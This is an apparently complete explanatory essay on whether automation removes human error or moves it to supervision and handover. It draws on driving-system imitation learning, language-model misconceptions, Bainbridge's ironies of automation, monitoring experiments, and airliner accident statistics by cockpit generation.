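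### How driving systems learn from people

Waymo ran into these problems early. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving and found that plain cloning still couldn't handle complex situations. The recordings lacked examples of recovery, so the researchers shifted the car off the driver's path in the data and showed the network a smooth way back. They also penalized the network for collisions and for leaving the road, and made some of the altered examples end in those events. In half of the examples they hid the car's past movement, so that the network couldn't succeed by merely continuing it.

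Four years later, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) went further by combining imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that score well. The system learned from recordings of more than 100,000 miles of city driving and also practised in simulation, where it lost points for collisions and for driving off the road. Imitation alone did well in ordinary situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest situations, the combination reduced failures by more than 38%.

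Reinforcement learning exposes a system to the consequences of actions that people didn't take, which recordings can't do. This directly addresses compounding error, because the system practises recovering from its own mistakes. Whether it also removes habits copied from people depends on what the designers score. For example, a penalty for collisions does little to correct a habit of not stopping fully at empty junctions.

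Waymo still combines the two methods. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that learns from recorded driving and then improves through reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo uses a separate model, called the Critic, to find poor driving. Because Waymo's cars only partly imitate humans, their safety record can't show whether imitation alone removes error.

Tesla's recent account to European regulators puts more weight on imitation, describing the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Those humans now include trained operators as well as customers. The operators have driven nearly two million miles in Europe to produce training data that Tesla calls "Golden Manual". Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023) reports Musk as saying that year that the way to fix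 a bad decision was to supply more video of good drivers in that situation. Paying people to drive well is a more reliable way to get such video than searching the public's recordings. It should help with rolling stops in particular, provided the operators come to a complete stop.

### Misconceptions and bugs in language models

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they can pick up false beliefs much as driving systems pick up rolling stops. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tried, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, as one would expect if better imitators also reproduce popular mistakes more faithfully.

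Later training removed a good deal of this. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples and ratings from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the new models gave truthful and informative answers to the same test about twice as often as GPT-3 had. Raters can mark down a myth they know is false, but they are less likely to catch one they believe. Tesla's graders have the same weakness with rolling stops.

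Software contains shared mistakes too. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the code that came just before small errors that programmers had made and later fixed. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and similar models helped avoid some of these errors, but they reproduced the known bug word for word up to twice as often as the known correction. This is fairly direct evidence of copying. In a broader test, the *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models coding tasks with a known risk of security flaws and found flaws in 45% of the code. Most of these models had been trained further after imitation, so that training had not reliably removed insecure code by then. However, Veracode did not trace the flaws to human examples, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger programmers.

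A model can make an error that resembles a human one without having copied it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) builds on a well-known experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each containing a nodule and a more urgent danger, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. The models mentioned the danger nearly every time when told to report all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

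The models' omission closely resembles the radiologists', but Shin doesn't claim that the models learned it from people, and notes that they lack the limited attention that probably causes it in humans. They may have been following a narrow instruction. The effect varied a lot across the seven models in the wider study, and one leading model reliably reported the dangers anyway. Shin also cites research in which language models showed human-like reasoning biases that later training suppressed. For a doctor relying on the model, the origin of the omission matters less than the possibility that both will miss the same thing. In a further test of 24 cases, a second model with an open-ended instruction to look for anything missing recovered every finding that the first had left out.

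## The view that error moves to supervision and handover

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people still leaves them with work to do, and that this work may be harder than the job the machine took over. By an irony she meant a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. These ran on engineered automation, so her argument doesn't depend on the machine having learned from people.

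### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable then make errors of their own. Bainbridge could give no figures for these errors, so this part of the argument rests on her judgement. The people who had collected data were reluctant to publish it, because some kinds of error may be reported more readily than others, and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

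Designers also leave operators with whatever they can't work out how to automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that operators get these tasks whether or not people are good at them, and that designers may give little thought to helping operators do them.

Bainbridge had some evidence that taking over requires skill. When experienced operators move a process from one steady level to another, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. When inexperienced operators do it, the output swings back and forth around the target. Skills also fade without use, particularly the sense of how hard to act and when. Bainbridge inferred that an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, though she cited no study that had followed operators from controlling a process to monitoring it. Lost skill matters more because a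 machine usually hands over when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how to diagnose faults fades in the same way. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire them.

A person controlling a process keeps a working picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions about what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. She inferred that someone who has to take over quickly will act on very little information.

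Automation can also hide a fault until it is severe, because a controller that corrects for the fault keeps the readings normal. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it could steer no further, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the ocean. Strauch, who took part in the investigation as an NTSB employee, says the investigators blamed the captain for not monitoring the instruments properly.

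Bainbridge thought people couldn't be expected to do such monitoring. She cited experiments showing that people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Plants had traditionally made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

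The operator must also judge a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only ask whether they seem acceptable, using the judgement that the designers considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. But this part of the argument rests on reasoning alone, and it probably goes too far. A pilot who couldn't calculate the most efficient descent can still see that the aircraft is too low. Bainbridge's argument is stronger where a bad decision looks reasonable until it is too late to correct.

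The view that error moves to supervision and handover is weaker for a machine that copies people, because the person supervising it may know how to do the task. Bainbridge advised that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods they can follow, even if others are more efficient. Copying people doesn't guarantee this, as Bratko's pole-balancing clone didn't push the cart the way its human source did.

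Bainbridge ended by tentatively suggesting that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators whose plant almost never needs them get none of the practice that others get from dealing with alarms all day. The suggestion depends on her claims about fading skills and missing information.

### Wrong settings and wrong modes

Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had made a similar argument about airliners in *Flight-deck automation: Promises and problems* (1980). They started from a series of 1970s accidents, and their concerns included crews entering wrong data and responding to false alarms. Bainbridge drew on their observation that people make the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment as when controlling something by hand. But a pilot who turns the wrong way will often notice within seconds, while one who types in the wrong course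 may get no sign of it until much later. In this case, automation has moved the error and made it harder to catch.

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a related problem with automation that has many modes. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its operators didn't expect and can't readily explain. Some mode changes happen without anyone pressing a button. The air safety magazine *HindSight* (2024) gives the example of altitude capture, when an aircraft passes from a climb into level flight at its assigned altitude. Pilots have to know these automatic mode changes to supervise them.

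An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Slides by the consultancy SA Technologies list a mode error as a possible cause. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as fast at a typical approach speed.

Strauch describes a clearer case from 2013, when a Boeing 777 struck the edge of a runway in San Francisco, killing three people. One pilot had manually reduced thrust, and in response the autothrottle, which normally holds the selected airspeed, stopped controlling it. The only sign was a small change on a display. The pilots didn't notice until seconds before the crash, when the aircraft was about 20 knots too slow. Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle could do this, so a design decision contributed to the accident along with poor monitoring.

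Misunderstood settings can also lead to a bad handover, as happened on the cruise ship Crown Princess. The captain and his deputy had set the ship's navigation system for the wrong sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. To silence an alarm, they raised the limit on how far the rudder could move, which made the wandering worse, and then they left the bridge. The second mate did not know about these settings. When the turns grew larger, he switched to manual steering, as crews learn to do, and set off increasingly large swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

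Strauch saw these swings as almost exactly what Bainbridge had predicted would happen when an operator takes over. They fit her description well, but they don't show that the second mate had lost a skill. He might have steered badly simply because nobody had told him what was happening.

### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Accidents can show that a kind of error happens, but measuring how automation changes people's performance takes an experiment. The oldest relevant experiments were about watching in general. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report each double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 25% in the second, and their performance declined little after that. This supports Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but most of Mackworth's watchers still caught most of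 the signals, so her phrase "humanly impossible" went beyond the evidence. However, the double steps came every few minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for a serious fault.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures.

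People whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, so boredom alone can't explain the misses. People who missed failures probably shifted their attention to the tasks that needed it and stopped checking the automated one, which seemed to be working without them. This is often a sensible way to divide attention, so not every miss is a sign of complacency.

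In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a type of program that usually applies rules taken from human specialists. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The effect depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the poorer grasp most likely came from switching from actively working through the problem to passively receiving answers. This supports Bainbridge's point about the working picture, and the use of an expert system suggests that the point also applies to human-imitating automation.

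### Counting the errors an aid removes

The experiments so far don't show whether people made more errors in total, which would require a comparison with a group doing the same task without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included such a group and reported that people without a computer aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. But a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, in Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, supports a different conclusion.

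Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target on a simulated flight display. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

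Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 of the same events for students without it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable in both announcing events and giving correct instructions, so they hadn't simply overestimated it.

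The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some figures in the middle rows are differences between Skitka's results.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about six fewer correct responses when it failed and about 11 more when it worked. They made about 30% fewer errors in total, 11.3 instead of 16.3, but more than half of their errors were on the 12 events where the aid had failed.

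The result depends on how often the aid fails. If the average gain from each correct instruction and the average loss from each failure had stayed the same, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. In practice, people might trust an aid that failed that often less. An aid that tended to fail on the most dangerous events could reduce errors but still increase harm.

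### How well the experiments carry over

The students in Skitka's experiment did the task for a little over an hour, and the aid failed about once every five or six minutes. Real automation usually fails far less often. That gives it fewer chances to mislead people, but they may also catch a smaller share of its failures. An experiment with frequent faults can't show which effect is larger.

The use of students is a smaller problem than it might seem. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training can't prevent automation bias. Training may still reduce the bias. In another of Skitka's experiments, warning students about both kinds of error lowered errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out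 of six, but had no effect on omissions. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind, which casts doubt on designs that rely on a second supervisor.

Automation can also help people with other parts of a job. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that automation helps most when people are busy. She claimed only that automation does not "necessarily" remove the difficulties, and her evidence doesn't support the general claim that it leaves total error unchanged.

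Strauch thought automation was causing new kinds of accident while helping to prevent many of the old ones. He judged that Bainbridge's ironies were still unresolved after 34 years, and probably would be for as long as automation could fail and people had to stand by in case it did. He added an irony of his own, that designers keep adding functions faster than companies train people to use them. But he also noted that accidents had become rarer in aviation, refineries and nuclear power stations, and gave several likely reasons, including more reliable equipment, better training, and automatic warnings of nearby terrain and other aircraft. He chose his accidents to illustrate Bainbridge's ideas, so they can't show whether automation causes more accidents than it prevents.

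### People who rescue the system

Counts of human error leave out the accidents people prevent. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that engineers treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, even though systems depend on it. Designers work from an imagined version of the job that always differs from the real one, so people adapt, sometimes by departing from procedures.

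One example comes from a study of anaesthetic teams by Cook and Woods (1996). The teams had a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They worked out an elaborate way to reconfigure the display before each operation, and did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. An observer who counted departures from the expected procedure might have recorded an error every time.

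Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots didn't know about pushed the nose down. They argue that Boeing kept pilots from preparing for this by hiding the software and insisting that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. The crashes are good evidence of an automation surprise, but weaker evidence that human adaptability rescues systems, because it didn't prevent them. Hollnagel and Dekker give no count of rescues to compare with the accidents that human variation causes. Such a count would be hard to make, since a successful rescue often leaves no accident to investigate.

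This objection also applies to the idea that copying people removes their errors. Methods that discard a pilot's slips because they are rare may also discard a good response to an unusual emergency. A cloned controller could be steadier than the pilot it copies on ordinary flights but worse in an emergency. The person supervising it would have to supply the missing response, possibly after months with nothing to do.

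## The view that the division of work decides

A fourth view holds that whether human error is removed or moved depends on which parts of a task the machine takes over and which it leaves to the person, not on automation as such. For example, a supervisor ends up with nothing to do for months because of how designers split the job. They could have automated less of it and left the person with something to do every few minutes.

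### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from the observation that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely take their place. They divided a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate separately. Treating a hospital patient involves all four:

- gathering information, as when a bedside monitor measures the patient's heart rate and temperature;
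- analysing it, as when a program combines those readings with blood tests and estimates the chance of an infection;
- choosing an action, as when a program recommends a drug and a dose;
- carrying it out, as when a pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can also have more or less automation. Sheridan and Verplank described a scale of automation levels in 1978. At a low level, the computer offers a person several options. Higher up, it acts on its own choice unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts alone. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave every treatment decision to a doctor. The SAE driving levels give each feature a single number, so they don't show such mixtures.

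### When the machine chooses the action

Some psychologists expect more automation to help people while it works and to hurt them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), describe how they had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

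In each experiment, people did the same job with at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage, or both. The jobs included simulated process control, air traffic control and supervising unmanned aircraft, and most participants were students. The systems were engineered aids and controllers, not machines trained on recordings of people.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. The table shows how each measure changed as automation increased. Situation awareness means a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next.

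| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation of the first two stages with automation that also chose or carried out the action. In those, tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers attribute this to people keeping track of the situation when they have to choose their own actions. If they are right, it would be safer to automate the analysis and leave the decision to a person who may have to take over.

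That advice rests on a figure of −0.90, which appears to be the average of only two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. Ranks also ignore size, so a slight loss after a breakdown counts as much as a disastrous one. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether the losses outweigh the gains, which also depends on how often the automation breaks down. In Skitka's experiment, the aid told students what to do, and they made more errors when it failed but fewer overall.

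### The dispute over nuclear plant crews

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that experiments on simple tasks would predict how professionals behave in a complicated plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they analysed an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer helped the crews follow the plant's operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

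Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenarios in a later reply to critics. For about half an hour, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The simulator then produced a disturbance, such as a leak, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events brought the faulty relief system into use, and each time the crew had to close a second valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

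More automation had no detectable effect on how fast or how well the crews responded, and their situation awareness scores went up. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes another simulator study with a similar result. Automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers examined 17 moments in the data when operators had probably lost track of the plant, but did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

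Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve experiment tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. A procedure system that still works may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the system itself to stop working or recommend a wrong step. They also criticised the awareness questionnaire for asking operators which readings were important rather than what the readings were. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

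Skraaning and Jamieson answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios. This gave the analysis a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but they still found no effect on speed or performance. They suggested that the operators may have complained because the new system was unfamiliar. Mica Endsley, who had run one of the early experiments on people losing track of automation, suspected that the order of the conditions had hidden an effect. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order.

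The objection about what failed is harder to dismiss. The stuck valve did stop the automated procedure, and automation in real plants often fails because equipment it depends on is faulty. But a procedure that stops warns the crew that something is wrong, and they would get no such warning if it carried on with wrong instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation need not make crews worse at handling a plant fault, but much weaker evidence about the effects of automation that misleads them.

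The trade-off sometimes appears in nuclear work too. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures supported good performance and lightened operators' workload but reduced their situation awareness. Professionals may still have an advantage that laboratory experiments remove. Shayne Loft, a psychologist whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, points out that experimenters usually schedule failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, Loft has seen people learn the circumstances in which it fails, which lets them predict when they will need to step in.

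### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the trouble comes from automation that gives people too little feedback, and that critics were wrong to blame the amount of automation. One of his examples was a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. Norman imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain isn't flying in either case, but a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

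In an incident reported in 1987, such a remark led an airliner's crew to find a fuel leak. The autopilot of the three-engined plane was turning the control wheel to balance a wing that was losing fuel, and neither pilot noticed, although the wheel was in plain view. Then the flight engineer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading, and the crew looked further and found the leak. When Norman took part in an informal replay in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the report of the incident.

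Silence is also dangerous when a person is flying. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway.

Norman's cases show that a fault can go unnoticed when nobody comments on it, but they don't show how to build a machine that comments well, and he admitted that nobody knew how. Cockpits and control rooms already had so many separate alarms that the alarms caused problems. Programming an autopilot to report a growing fuel imbalance would be easy, but the next fault would be a different one. He concluded that automation should be either less intelligent or more intelligent, because the level in between was the worst. In a later essay on cars, Norman argued against requiring a trained driver to sit ready behind the controls,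 though he granted that the requirement sounds sensible.

Experiments partly support his remedy. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making automation's activity more visible helped when it controlled individual plant components, but they did not find this benefit when it carried out procedures. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, describes cases in which flight crews still didn't get the information they needed about what the automatic flight system was doing.

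Copying a person's actions wouldn't solve this problem. A system trained on recordings of a first officer's control movements could learn to correct for a leaking wing, but the recordings would not contain the officer's remark that something seemed wrong.

### Limiting people instead of replacing them

Some automation only restricts what a person can do. The simulated plant in one of Jamieson and Skraaning's studies had interlocks, which block certain actions when they would be dangerous, and controllers, which take over part of the operator's job by regulating things like temperature and pressure. With an interlock, the operator still does the job, and so keeps the skills and the up-to-date understanding of the plant that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose.

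When a controller fails, somebody has to take over, but a failed interlock does no harm unless the operator also attempts a dangerous action. If operators attempt one ten times a year and the interlock fails to block one attempt in a thousand, a dangerous action would get through about once a century.

A limit can also block an action that the situation requires. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris distinguish "hard" automation, which can overrule the person, from "soft" automation, which the person can override. Airbus's flight envelope protection, which keeps pilots within set limits, is hard. Young and colleagues point out that the crew of the 747 needed control inputs beyond such limits to pull out of their dive, though hard protection might have prevented the dive.

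A driver with automatic emergency braking still drives the car, while partial driving automation turns the driver into a supervisor. If emergency braking fails to react to a stopped car, a driver steering by hand is more likely to be looking at the road than one who is supervising. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether driver and machine should steer together or take turns.

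A limiting system could itself learn from people, for example by blocking any action that skilled operators almost never take. It would catch slips, but it would allow bad habits that the operators share and might block an unusual action in an emergency.

### Keeping supervisors in practice

Where a machine does the whole task, designers can still give the supervisor some practice. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested one way to do this in 1996, with a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. Over three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The engine task stayed automated for everyone else.

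All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. The experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last for weeks.

Manual practice also brings back the errors that automation was meant to remove. In the earlier invented example, people working unaided caused 100 harms in a million tasks, while the machine made 20 unannounced errors and its supervisor caught half, leaving ten harms. If people took the task back for a ninth of the time, as in the experiment, they would cause about 11 harms in those periods alone. That would be worse than having no practice, even if they then caught every machine error. If they took it back for a hundredth of the time, they would cause about one harm. Leaving aside the extra handovers,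 the practice would be worthwhile if it raised the share of machine errors they caught from 50% to 55%. Practice therefore needs to be brief or take place where mistakes do little harm, such as in a simulator.

Another remedy comes from airport security, where screeners do the searching themselves but, like supervisors, have to spot something that almost never appears. Screening software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. This makes weapons seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

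Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported laboratory experiments on this principle in 2007. People missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback worked. People continued to miss fewer targets after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

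Rarity had made people less willing to report a target, but no less able to tell one from a harmless object. The remedy therefore probably increases false alarms as well as reducing misses. At an airport, more false alarms mean opening more bags, but a supervisor who wrongly overrides an automated car could cause a crash.

Companies could insert deliberate errors into a machine's work in the same way, but supervisors would get practice only with errors that somebody had thought of. This is especially a weakness with a machine that copies people, because its most dangerous errors may look normal to both the supervisor and whoever designs the tests.

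### What the four views disagree about

If automation mainly removes error, total accidents should have fallen as airliners became more automated, even after counting the new kinds of accident. If it mainly moves error to handovers, we would expect drivers who have to take back control from an automated car to often do so too late or badly. The division of work may also determine whether a supervising driver adds any safety, since a driver who makes a mediocre system safer could be useless or even harmful in a better one. In process plants, the hardest disagreement is over who should handle a fault so rare that operators have never seen it and designers never planned for it.

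Most of the evidence on these points concerns engineered automation, whose supervisors watch instruments or the road. An AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may produce a long report or thousands of lines of code. Its supervisor has to judge whether that work is right, so findings about pilots and plant operators may not apply.

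## Did total error fall? The record of airliners

Airliners have the longest good record of what happens when a machine takes over skilled work and people stay on to supervise it. Their autopilots are engineered and don't imitate pilots, unlike the cloned controllers that researchers flew in simulators in the 1990s. The record is therefore evidence about supervision and handover, but it can't show whether copying people removes their errors.

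### Accident rates by generation

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The table uses figures from *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, which Airbus published in February 2026. Each rate is an average over ten years, because fatal accidents are now too rare for a single year's figure to mean much.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
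|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus plots a rate for a generation of airliners only for years in which that generation made more than a million flights, so the first two rates are much older than the others. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if it killed or seriously injured anyone, and leaves out terrorism, sabotage and suicide.

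Accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea, usually because they have lost track of where they are, fell by 87% from the second generation of airliners to the third. Airbus credits the flight management computer, which works out the aircraft's position and route, and a display that shows them on a map. It also credits a terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is heading into it.

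Accidents in which the crew loses control in flight fell by 91% from the third generation of airliners to the fourth. Airbus credits flight envelope protection, which fly-by-wire made possible. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can therefore block a dangerous command. A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack, until the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only to a safe angle of attack and hold it there. The NTSB judged that this protection helped when US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds in 2009, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River.

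The terrain alarm warns the pilot and envelope protection limits what the pilot can do, but neither takes over the pilot's job. Both therefore fit the view that the division of work matters more than the amount of automation. Airbus's figures provide much less evidence about the autopilot, which does replace the pilot for most of a flight.

### Other explanations for the fall

Much else changed between the 1970s and the 2020s. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines began training crews to share work and challenge each other's mistakes. Airbus itself gives regulation, training and safety culture a good part of the credit. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, a US safety programme that began in 1998 used a package of measures to cut the fatality rate of US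 commercial flights by 83% by 2007. New aircraft alone can't explain such a fast drop, because airlines keep jets for decades.

The 87% and 91% falls have the same weakness. Airbus shows them alongside averages for the whole period from 1958 to 2025, so the third generation's average includes the more dangerous 1980s and the second generation's goes back to the 1960s. For collisions with terrain, the timing does support the claim that the technology helped. Over the last 20 years, the share of flights with both a flight management computer and a terrain warning system rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal collisions with terrain fell by 94%. But over roughly the same period, airports introduced approaches that guide aircraft down a set slope, and the working group also credits these for the fall.

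A fairer test compares the third and fourth generations from 2016 to 2025, when both flew under much the same rules and air traffic control. Their rates were 0.14 and 0.04, respectively. Loss of control accounts for more than half of the gap, with a rate of 0.06 for the third generation and zero for the fourth, as one would expect if envelope protection works.

The two generations may still differ in age, airlines and routes, and routes could matter a great deal. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025*, which summarises figures from the airlines' trade association, puts the rate of all accidents in Africa at 7.86 per million flights, about six times the world average. Older designs will look less safe than they are if they do more of their flying in riskier places.

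Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Two of its decisions make that generation look better. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, a recent aircraft that crashed twice, in the third generation. This is defensible, because Airbus defines the fourth generation by fly-by-wire and envelope protection, and the MAX is an update of a much older design. Airbus also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

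Airbus's traffic figures suggest that each generation made roughly 150 million flights in the decade, which implies about 21 fatal accidents for the third and six for the fourth. Moving the two MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 changes those numbers to 19 and nine, or about 0.13 and 0.06 per million flights. By this rough calculation, the fourth generation's rate rises from less than a third of the third generation's to about half.

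Accident rates also don't reflect how many people each accident kills. The trade association, whose count includes the 787, recorded fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 (51, down from 54) but more deaths (394, up from 244). Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

These figures don't separate the effect of automation from that of other changes, but they do limit how much harm the new kinds of error can have done. Even if automation caused every fatal accident in the fourth generation, through inattentive supervisors, bad handovers and faulty design, it would account for only 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, or 0.06 with the adjustments above, compared with a rate of 1.11 in the second generation's last plotted decade. Errors created by automation have therefore cancelled very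 little of the gain in safety.

### The errors that remain

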